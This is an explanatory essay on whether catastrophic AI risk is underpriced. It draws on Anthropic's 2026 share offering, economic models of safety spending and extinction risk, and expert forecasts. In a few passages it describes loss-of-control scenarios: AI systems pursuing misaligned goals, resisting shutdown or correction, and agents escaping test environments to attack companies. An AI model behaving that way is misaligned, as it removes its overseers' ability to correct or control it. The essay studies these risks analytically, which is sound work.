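# Is catastrophic risk from frontier AI underpriced? The evidence from models, forecasts, markets, insurance, company conduct and law

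## What underpricing a catastrophic risk means

Economists, AI researchers and company executives disagree about whether companies, investors and governments give enough weight to the chance that the most capable AI systems cause a disaster. Those who think the weight is too small call the risk underpriced. Anthropic's share sale in autumn 2026 made the dispute concrete. In October the San Francisco company, which makes the Claude chatbot, filed a prospectus telling investors that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). In November investors bought about $93.5 billion of the shares, by Anthropic's own figures (2026). This was the largest share offering on record, ahead of SpaceX's $86 billion offering in June (The Korea Times, *Anthropic files for potentially biggest IPO ever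 despite CEO's AI risk warning*, 2026).

Whether the risk was underpriced depends on why investors bought despite the warning. They may have ignored it. They may have believed it and bought anyway, since staying out of the offering would not make them any safer from an AI disaster. Or they may have taken it as a routine legal precaution. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

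### The risk in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a national or global disaster, but writers use different thresholds, so their figures are often not comparable. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most catastrophes are not existential. The 1918 influenza, for example, killed tens of millions of people, but societies recovered. A tail risk, named for the thin end of a probability curve, is the chance of an outcome that is unlikely but far worse than the usual range.

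People in the field often use "p(doom)" for the chance that AI ends in disaster, but they define it differently. The Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), from a centre that polls economists, defines it as the chance that AI leads to an extinction-level event. *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), a lecture by Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, defines it as the odds of catastrophe once advanced AI exists. Someone who thinks advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance of ending in disaster if it does, could answer 5% or 10%, depending on whether the figure assumes that advanced AI arrives.

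Writers on the subject mostly describe two routes to the harm. One is misuse, in which people use a model to attack computer networks and infrastructure, or to develop chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic listed both dangers in its filing, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Leigh cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in all, and concludes that a lack of capability held the attackers back. The worry is that AI will supply some of that capability.

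The other route is loss of control. Developers train a system towards a goal that differs from what they meant, and the system pursues it too competently for anyone to correct in time. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes a harmless case, in which a program rewarded for collecting points in a racing game learned to drive in circles picking up points and never finished the race. The same kind of mistake could be dangerous in a far more capable system, because holding resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any goal. Some AI agents have already escaped test environments and attacked companies, as CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026) mentions, though the results were far from catastrophic.

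### A weight and a benchmark

Underpricing a risk means giving it less weight in prices, spending or rules than its probability and harm justify. Any claim that a risk is underpriced must therefore compare an observable weight, such as an insurance premium, a safety budget or a fine, with a stated benchmark, which is an independent estimate of what that weight should be.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that each year carries a 0.5% chance of an AI disaster costing $2 trillion. The expected cost is then $10 billion a year. A society that cared only about average losses would pay up to that amount each year to eliminate the risk. If it valued eliminating the risk at only $1 billion a year, it would be underpricing the risk by $9 billion a year on this benchmark.

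If the disaster kills people, the $2 trillion has to include a value for their deaths. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If people will each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million, and 200,000 deaths would account for the whole $2 trillion.

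Most people would pay more than the expected cost to avoid a large loss. A household that spends $100,000 a year and faces a 0.5% chance of losing half of that has an expected loss of $250. Economists often assume that each halving of spending hurts by the same amount, whatever the starting level. Under that assumption, the household would pay about $346 to avoid the risk. If the possible loss were 90% instead, the expected loss would be $450, but the household would pay about $1,145. The amount above the expected loss is called the risk premium, and it rises steeply as the possible loss approaches 100%.

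The premium above $10 billion therefore depends a good deal on who bears the $2 trillion loss. Divided evenly among 8 billion people, the loss is $250 each, and the premium is small. If the same loss falls on 20 million people, it is $100,000 each, which would ruin many of them, and a government acting on their behalf should be willing to pay well over $10 billion a year.

For extinction the sum fails. Push the household's possible loss to 100% and, on the same assumption, no payment short of everything it has is too large, which is not an answer anyone can budget with. There is also no repair bill to put in place of the $2 trillion. Leigh sets out the difficulty with a standard formula for social welfare:

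W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here c_t is consumption at time t, u is the wellbeing it brings, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, E is the expected value, and S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. In an ordinary disaster c_t falls and then recovers, but extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, so all the wellbeing that would have followed is lost.

How large a loss extinction would be depends on moral choices that no data can settle. On the total view, the loss includes all the worthwhile lives that would have come later. On a person-affecting view, it includes only the loss to people alive at the time, because people who never exist are not harmed. The discount rate matters just as much. At 5% a year, Leigh points out, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all 8 billion people now living. Two economists who agree on the probability of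 extinction can therefore set benchmarks that are orders of magnitude apart. They can partly avoid this problem by leaving out future generations and asking only what people alive today would pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying.

### Three failures

In a hypothetical case, one AI developer controls the whole risk of the recoverable disaster, which has an expected cost of $10 billion a year. A safety measure costing $3 billion a year would halve the chance of disaster. The developer turns it down, even though it would save society $5 billion a year in expected losses and is therefore worth having.

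It may make a forecast error by getting the odds wrong. If it believes the yearly chance is 0.05% when it is actually 0.5%, it sees an expected cost of $1 billion, and the measure seems to save only half a billion. One reason to expect such errors with AI is that estimates of species-ending risks rest on sparse evidence, models and expert judgement, whereas a fire insurer can work from long records, in which about one house in 300 burns each year. In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) adds a psychological reason: people judge a risk partly by the emotions it provokes, and so play down some dangers and exaggerate others.

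The developer may instead have the odds exactly right but not have to pay for all the damage. If everything it owns is worth $200 billion, no court can collect more than that from it. Its expected cost is 0.5% of $200 billion, which is again $1 billion, so it still declines. The uncollected damage is an externality, a cost that one party's decision imposes on others. Khomyn, in *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights the growing risks*, says that each AI company bears a fraction of the cost of getting safety wrong and keeps the rewards of moving fast. Leigh extends the argument to countries, which can each hope that others will pay for safeguards, and to future generations, who cannot vote, sue or buy insurance. His phrase "underpriced social costs in the tail" refers mainly to this failure, although he also discusses mistaken estimates.

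The two developers look identical from outside because both act as though a $10 billion risk were a $1 billion risk. Telling them apart requires knowing what they believe and who would bear the loss. If a developer's estimates differ from those of people with good forecasting records, or from the results of safety tests, that suggests a forecast error. If its private estimates are high but it spends little on safety, and the law leaves most of the loss with the public, that suggests an externality. Wiggins finds it odd that some people at the frontier of AI think disaster is possible while development continues at extraordinary speed, and he explains this by how people feel about risk. An externality would explain it at least as well, since a company that slows down alone gives up profits and removes only part of the danger.

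The remedies differ too. The first developer needs better information. If it sees convincing evidence that the chance is 0.5%, and expects to pay for the damage, it will buy the measure. The second developer already knows the chance but needs a reason to care about the other $1.8 trillion. Ordinary liability cannot provide one, because the developer could not pay the claims. A legal duty to adopt the measure would work, and compulsory insurance might too, if insurers were willing to sell it. Khomyn proposes mandatory independent testing before release.

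A market is missing when no one will sell protection, even to a developer that judges the odds correctly, accepts full responsibility and wants to insure. Without trades, no price forms. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned in its filing that insurers, possibly even the industry as a whole, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* attributes insurers' reluctance to AI being a matter of uncertainty rather than risk, meaning that the evidence is too thin to put numbers on the probabilities. Protection against extinction is worthless because neither the seller nor the buyer would be around to settle a claim.

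Markets do respond to some AI risks. The same article describes investors bidding up the shares of cyber-security companies partly out of concern about AI-enabled hacking. It also reports a challenge from the economist Tyler Cowen, who wants people who predict doom to bet on it because, if they are right, signs of trouble should move prices well before the end. His argument is fair for disasters that build up slowly and leave time to spend the winnings, but it is much weaker for one that arrives suddenly or whose early signs look to traders like good news about a powerful product.

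A missing price is easily mistaken for a price of zero. An insurer that refuses to quote may think the risk is negligible, enormous or impossible to estimate, so the evidence to look for is the refusal and the reasons insurers give for it. Where the harm is recoverable, a government can help a market form, for instance by covering losses above a certain size. No market can price extinction, so the public has to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

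### Overpricing

Each of these failures can also lead to overpricing. People may overestimate a danger because frightening stories are easy to remember. A regulator who expects to be blamed for a disaster, but not for a medicine that arrives five years late, has a reason to be too strict. Insurers who cannot tell dangerous uses of AI from safe ones may charge too much for both.

Brookings made a case of this sort in July 2025. It accepted that controlling highly capable AI was a real and unsolved problem, but held that such systems were remote and that policymakers with limited resources should address more urgent harms first. Part of that case is now weaker. Brookings found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician, and fifteen months later Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its models "increasingly perform our research". Money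 and attention spent on one risk are still unavailable for another, but the case for putting other harms first now needs an argument that does not depend on the danger being remote. President Trump has gone much further and called the potential harms a "hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*; if he is right, almost any weight given to them is too much.

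### What a good test needs

A good test of underpricing starts from a quantity that people outside the company or agency can observe, such as a premium, a budget, a penalty or a change in share price. General statements of concern are not enough, because a company or agency can make them without giving anything up.

A claim of underpricing also needs a benchmark independent of the quantity being tested, and both must refer to the same harm over the same period. A forecast of human extinction by 2100, for example, cannot be used to set the premium for a one-year cyber policy. Benchmarks are harder to build without a past AI catastrophe to learn from, but they are still possible. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe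 AI risks.

Finally, the test has to exclude rival explanations, which is difficult with the Anthropic listing. Strong demand for the shares might mean that buyers thought catastrophe unlikely, but it could have other causes. An analyst in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) attributed some of the demand to fear of missing a rare opportunity, and funds that track a share index buy whatever the index contains. Some investors may even have taken the warnings as encouragement. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, called the prospect of an AI apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". No one has established what the shares would have sold for if every buyer had weighed the risk correctly. The listing therefore supplies an observable quantity, but neither a benchmark to compare it with nor a way to exclude rival explanations. Deciding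 beforehand which result would count against underpricing also helps, because otherwise a high share price can be read as complacency and a low one as fear.

Economic models and probability forecasts help set benchmarks against which to compare interest rates, share prices, insurance terms, company safety budgets, laws and public spending. Earlier disasters offer some guide to how well markets foresee them. Incidents and capability tests provide evidence of how large the danger from AI is, and news coverage and opinion polls show how much attention people give it.

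## Economic models of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates what share of gross domestic product (GDP), the yearly output of an economy, a country should spend to make an AI catastrophe less likely. He counts only the lives of people already alive, which avoids the dispute over how much weight to give future generations. Under most of the assumptions he tries, the country should spend at least 1% of GDP a year. Gilson (2026) puts that at more than $310 billion for the United States, and reports Jones saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

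### Covid and the value of a life

Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed roughly 0.3% of Americans. The country lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on work, travel and shopping to avoid the virus. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade, so he suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He does not claim that 4% was the right amount. An earlier model he built with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, which used an early mortality estimate of 0.44%, implied that society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

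The comparison with Covid supports a smaller budget than it first seems to, because the pandemic was short and Jones proposes to spend every year for a decade or more. If the Covid loss was 4% of a single year's output, the equivalent for a 1% risk is about 13% of one year's output in total, or 0.7% a year spread over twenty years.

His second calculation gives a much larger figure. US agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP per head. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do, so a budget also has to reflect how much the spending would reduce the risk.

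### The full model

Jones's model treats extinction as a single gamble at the end of a dangerous period, which lasts ten years in his baseline. During those years society spends a share x of its income on safety. The risk it then faces is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if society spends nothing, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. As x rises, the last term shrinks towards zero, leaving only the risk that spending cannot remove. Society should keep spending until a little more safety is worth no more than the consumption given up for it.

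In the baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. Jones values a life at about 180 times an average American's annual consumption. With these inputs, the optimum is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The optimum falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is halved, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if Jones gives some weight to one future generation.

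Because he is unsure of the inputs, Jones also runs 10 million simulations that draw them at random, with the initial risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Spending is zero when the risk is very small or spending would barely reduce it. Raising the upper limit on the risk from 2% to 10% increases the average to 20.7% and cuts the share of runs with zero spending to 13%.

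These results are hard to reconcile with simpler arithmetic. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, but it lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy appears to come from mismatched units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in single years of consumption, which overvalues lives relative to money by a factor of about ten. With both in the same units, optimal spending in the baseline is zero, and Jones's figures of 15.8% and 8.3% are optimal at initial risks of 10% and 5%. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages are probably too high as well.

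The case for a large budget therefore holds for someone who accepts the 5% risk that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers. For someone who thinks the risk is 1%, it holds only if safety spending works better than he assumes, which it may. His baseline implies that the first $100 billion would lower the risk by about one-thousandth of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, and with about 340 million Americans to protect, the spending would have to lower the risk by roughly three-thousandths of a point to pay for itself. If some effective measures are cheap, the first dollars could lower it by far more. In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. That depends on how much the spending would lower the risk, which no one has measured.

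### How much risk faster growth is worth

The spending model assumes that AI will be developed. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones had asked whether society should develop it at all if it would bring rapid growth but might kill everyone. In the simplest version of that paper's model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year it runs, and society chooses when to stop it.

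Whether society would run the AI, and for how long, depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under log utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society would run the AI for 40 years. It would accept a 33% chance of extinction over that period and, if it survived, consume 55 times as much as before. If the yearly risk were 2%, society would never run the AI.

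Economists describe faster-fading gains with a higher number for risk aversion, with log utility at 1. Jones uses a second version of the model, in which society takes the whole risk at once, to find the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| What AI delivers if it goes well | Close to log utility | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
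| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

In the 2025 slides, Jones describes a fall from 33% to "2% or less", which fits a risk aversion of 3 better than one of 2.

The fall is so steep because wellbeing has a ceiling once risk aversion exceeds 1. Jones sets the value of being dead at zero and assumes that a year of life is now worth six years of consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, that puts an average American's wellbeing at 6 and the ceiling at 7. Even infinite wealth could raise wellbeing by only a sixth, so a person should accept at most a 1-in-7 chance of death to get it if their living standard would otherwise never change. If it would instead grow by an ordinary 2% a year, that growth would provide half of the gain anyway, and the limit drops to about 7%.

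Longer lives have no such ceiling. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year raises life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. After discounting, this makes the future worth about a third more, which is enough to justify a 25% risk even without growth. People in the model care only about their total chance of dying, whether from cancer or in an AI catastrophe.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on AI's benefits. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk shrinks towards zero as the discount rate falls, because a very long future is at stake. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. Poor people have more reason than rich people to take the gamble, because they gain more from extra consumption.

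Economists disagree about which column of the table to use. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reviewed the evidence in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of conference slides on the 2025 paper. Studies of how the value people put on their own lives rises with income imply a risk aversion of about 0.3 to 0.8, below even the value of 1 that log utility assumes. Other methods often give figures above 1. The choice matters less in the spending model, which takes the value of life directly from present-day figures. Using log utility there raises the published baseline only from 15.8% to about 18%.

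Jones's results in *The A.I. Dilemma* show which assumptions a person must hold to accept a given risk. He cautions that they are neither predictions nor prescriptions, as Stanford GSB's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024) reports. The 10% growth rate and the 1% yearly risk are illustrative, and he calls the risk figures "completely made up".

### A much stricter threshold

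Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a far more cautious answer in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). They compare a world in which people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year with one in which AI runs the economy and consumption grows by 30% a year. In their model, if the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human flourishing, everyone dies as soon as it takes over. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, they find that developing the AI is justified only if the probability of misalignment is below 0.28%. The threshold is about 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2, and 45% with log utility.

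Risk aversion only partly explains why the published thresholds are so low. They match a calibration in which people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. With a risk aversion of 1.5, they already have more than 99% of the wellbeing that any amount of wealth could bring, so growth can add almost nothing. The same calibration values a year of life at more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's work. If we use Jones's figure and leave growth, discounting and risk aversion unchanged, the threshold rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The low threshold therefore comes largely from an implied value of life far above the one that US agencies use.

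Growiec and Prettner also consider slower disasters, such as an AI that starts with good goals but refuses correction when those goals later prove harmful. If this would kill everyone after 50 years and the immediate risk is close to zero, their baseline planner accepts about a 1.2% chance of it. If extinction is certain, the planner goes ahead only when extinction is at least 196 years away.

They then ask what society should pay to make AI safe, assuming no one can stop its development. Even with log utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that current underinvestment in safety research is "colossal". But they calculate willingness to pay for complete safety and, unlike Jones, do not model how much risk a given amount of research would remove, so their result would not justify a large budget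 if the research achieved little.

Their account of who decides is more relevant to underpricing. They expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide whether to take the gamble, and suspect that these people are unusually tolerant of existential risk. Jones also wonders in his slides whether entrepreneurs are less averse to risk than most people. If so, a developer could know the odds, expect to die with everyone else if things went wrong, and still take a risk that most of the public would refuse.

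### Waiting to learn more

Society can usually revise its decisions about a technology as it learns more. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), model a technology that spreads through many sectors of the economy while people learn how harmful it is. In their model, adoption should start slowly and then speed up, because starting in a few sectors limits the damage if the technology proves dangerous, and the other sectors can still adopt it if it proves safe.

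Faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. In the published version, this happens when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, so a more useful technology also does more harm if it goes wrong. Firms that do not bear all of the damage adopt it at the wrong pace. A regulation that treats every sector alike helps but is generally not enough to correct this.

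This argument depends on how people learn about harms. Joshua Gans points out in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2024) that regulators may discover some harms only by watching people use AI. Delaying adoption then delays learning too, so faster adoption can be better, especially if society can reverse it. This reasoning is plausible for faulty medical software or online fraud, but it applies poorly to extinction, which no one could observe and then reverse, although smaller incidents might give warning of it.

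### Fat tails

The climate economist Martin Weitzman gave a reason to distrust all such calculations. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that when people have little evidence about extreme outcomes, the worst of them can dominate the result. This depends on how fast the probability of a disaster falls as its severity rises. Under a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the probability falls so quickly that the worst cases add little, but under a fat-tailed one it falls slowly enough that the harm can grow faster than the probability shrinks.

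If risk aversion is 2, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. If the chance of each further halving is more than a quarter of the chance of the one before, each halving adds more than the last to the expected value of an extra dollar, so that value has no upper limit. Society should then apparently give up almost everything to protect itself. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. He thought such slowly shrinking probabilities, or fat tails, were the natural result of estimating an unfamiliar danger from limited data, and there is even less of a record for AI than for the climate.

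William Nordhaus, another climate economist, gave the main reply in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). The infinite result requires both a sufficiently fat tail and a value of consumption that rises without limit as people approach destitution. If there is a limit on the tail or on how bad an outcome can be, the result becomes finite. Societies also face many conceivable catastrophes without spending everything they have on any of them.

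Jones's models avoid the problem in the way Nordhaus suggested in his reply, by treating the loss from extinction as the remaining value of people's lives, which is large but finite. Weitzman's argument still matters because the evidence on extreme outcomes does not determine where the floor should be, so the modeller has to choose it. The difference between Jones's thresholds and those of Growiec and Prettner shows how much depends on that choice.

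### Putting a price on extinction

Economists infer the $10 million figure mostly from small risks, for instance from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Someone who will pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would not necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 chance, because most people do not have $100,000 to spare. People's actions as a society imply much lower values:

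| Basis for the value | Value of one life | Removing a 1% risk, per person | Share of GDP a year, over twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies | $10 million | $100,000 | 5.9% |
| Output lost to Covid | about $1.1 million | about $11,000 | 0.7% |
| Asteroid defence | about $750,000 | $7,500 | 0.4% |

The Covid row assumes that the lost output prevented about as many deaths as the virus caused. The economist Judy Chevalier inferred the asteroid figure from what society spends on preventing impacts, and Gans reports it in *I think we will be ok*, his response to Jones's paper. Neither figure shows that $10 million is too high. If governments neglect unlikely catastrophes, their asteroid budgets are also too small, and a benchmark inferred from those budgets would be too low.

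Extinction may also be worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Jones's models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and he acknowledges that many people would disagree. One reason, given by Growiec and Prettner, is that when only some people die, the survivors can have children and carry on, but nobody can after extinction. Anyone who accepts this would want more protection than the value of a statistical life implies.

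### What safety spending buys

Jones treats safety as something a society can buy while AI development carries on. Lashkari doubts that the two can be separated, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. Gans says that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically. In that case, the main downside of safety is the benefit that people lose by waiting.

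The loss from delaying AI could be very large. In Jones's example, AI halves a death rate of 1% a year, so each year of delay would mean about 40 million more deaths in a world of 8 billion people. If every life counts equally, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point to offset those deaths. The loss would be much smaller if AI brought wealth but no medical breakthroughs.

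Tom Houlden tested a pause in an extension of Jones's model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. He assumed that a six-month pause would cut the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, and that AI would afterwards bring 30% growth. The pause helped only when extra consumption kept much of its value and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut. In the best case it raised the value of the future by 3.27%, and in some other cases it lowered it by around 0.4%. Houlden also found that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the model includes ordinary growth, because society would still get richer without AI.

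Rules meant to prevent harm can also discourage useful work. Gans cites a study that found patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of legal liability. Some safety work doesn't have this drawback. For instance, a better test for dangerous behaviour could let developers release safe systems sooner.

### Relying on contested probabilities

None of these models estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe. Jones takes 1% as a cautious starting point because the median answer in a survey of AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Growiec and Prettner list published figures ranging from below 0.01% to above 95%. Lashkari warns that surveys can mislead, partly because people tend to overstate small probabilities.

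Gans questions the probability on other grounds. He argues that AI is too valuable for society to slow down, so a superintelligent system would face little risk of being shut off and have little reason to kill people in self-defence. That would make one route to disaster less likely, but the argument does not cover misuse, which Gans thinks deserves more attention, or a system that harms people to get resources they also need.

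People who distrust every estimate can plan for the worst plausible one, an approach economists call ambiguity aversion. Lashkari suggests adding it to Jones's model. It would usually favour more caution, but not necessarily more spending, because the worst case might be one in which the risk is high and safety research does nothing to reduce it. In that case, only slowing down would help.

Using the standard value of a life, the models support spending several percent of GDP on AI safety if the risk is around 5% and the spending works about as well as Jones assumes, even without counting future generations. If the risk is well below 1%, large budgets make sense only if some safety measures are much more effective than he assumes in his baseline.

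If a life is valued at $10 million, Americans together should be willing to pay about $34 billion for each thousandth of a percentage point taken off the risk of extinction. A safety measure that could credibly achieve that reduction for much less, but still went unfunded, would point to underpricing. Evidence that large increases in safety spending did not make dangerous failures less likely would count against the claim that budgets are too small.

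## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Researchers have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, which the economic models take as given, by asking AI specialists and experienced forecasters. AI researchers give a median of 5% or 10% for human extinction or something comparably bad. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who have unusually accurate track records, put it at 0.38%.

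### Surveys of AI researchers

The 5% that Jones uses comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or journals. Randomly chosen groups each received one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures where people survive but lose control for good.

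| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The 10% is odd because extinction from an inability to control AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than the broader event. No researcher saw both questions, so none of them contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause seems to have raised the estimates.

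The means are about two to three times the medians because some people gave very high figures. Someone who trusts every respondent equally and wants to calculate expected loss should use the mean, which makes the benchmark much higher. The median is safer if the highest answers are careless or come from people with unusual views.

Only one of the survey questions specifies a time period, which is a century. Jones's baseline uses the risk over ten years, so the survey figure isn't directly comparable. Spread evenly over a century, a 5% risk is about 0.5% a decade, well below the roughly 2.4% at which spending becomes worthwhile in his baseline once the units match. The risk is probably not spread evenly, since it depends on when very capable systems arrive.

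AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median probability given for extinction or disempowerment was 10% and the mean 18%, from 1,489 answers, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. The median had doubled from 5% in 2023, while the mean rose much less. A fairly small shift in opinion could have doubled the median, because people tend to answer in round numbers and between 41% and 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the question, already gave at least 10%.

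Researchers may also have become more willing to slow AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, about 35% told AI Impacts that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% chose faster progress. The two surveys asked different questions, so this is weak evidence of a change.

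### Who answers, and how people ask

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10% in the following round. People worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. To limit this bias, Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague about the subject and offered $50 for taking part, and they found no sign of a large bias when they checked. Without such precautions, the bias could be very large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard, asked almost the same question beforehand, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%.

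AI experts differ in how well they know the arguments about AI risk. Field surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that many had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates of it. They may have learned something that others had missed, or they may have started thinking about the subject because it already worried them.

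The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the forecaster's expertise does. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment from the 2022 tournament's research in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when people first saw example odds for other rare events. Wording also affects AI researchers' answers, even though they are more used to numbers. Those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave 2047 as the even-odds date, whereas those asked when machines could do every occupation gave 2116.

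### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or other dangers. They made their own forecasts, argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and then revised. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI:

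| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both groups thought a catastrophe much more likely than extinction, which the sceptics' arguments help to explain. They argued that an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing the millions of people who live in remote places, and that people would fight back. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, says that a designed pathogen fails if a single step in making it goes wrong. Other forecasters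 replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, and that a system able to improve itself could find methods nobody has considered. The sceptics' arguments are weaker against a disaster that kills 10% of humanity, which is also the more useful benchmark for a government deciding how much to spend on recoverable disasters.

Disagreement over when advanced AI would arrive explains only a small part of the gap between the groups. Among those who answered a follow-up survey, superforecasters had put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.225% and AI experts had put it at 2%, a ninefold difference. When they assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070, the figures rose to 1% and 6%, a sixfold difference. With the deadline extended to 2200, the figures were 3% and 7%.

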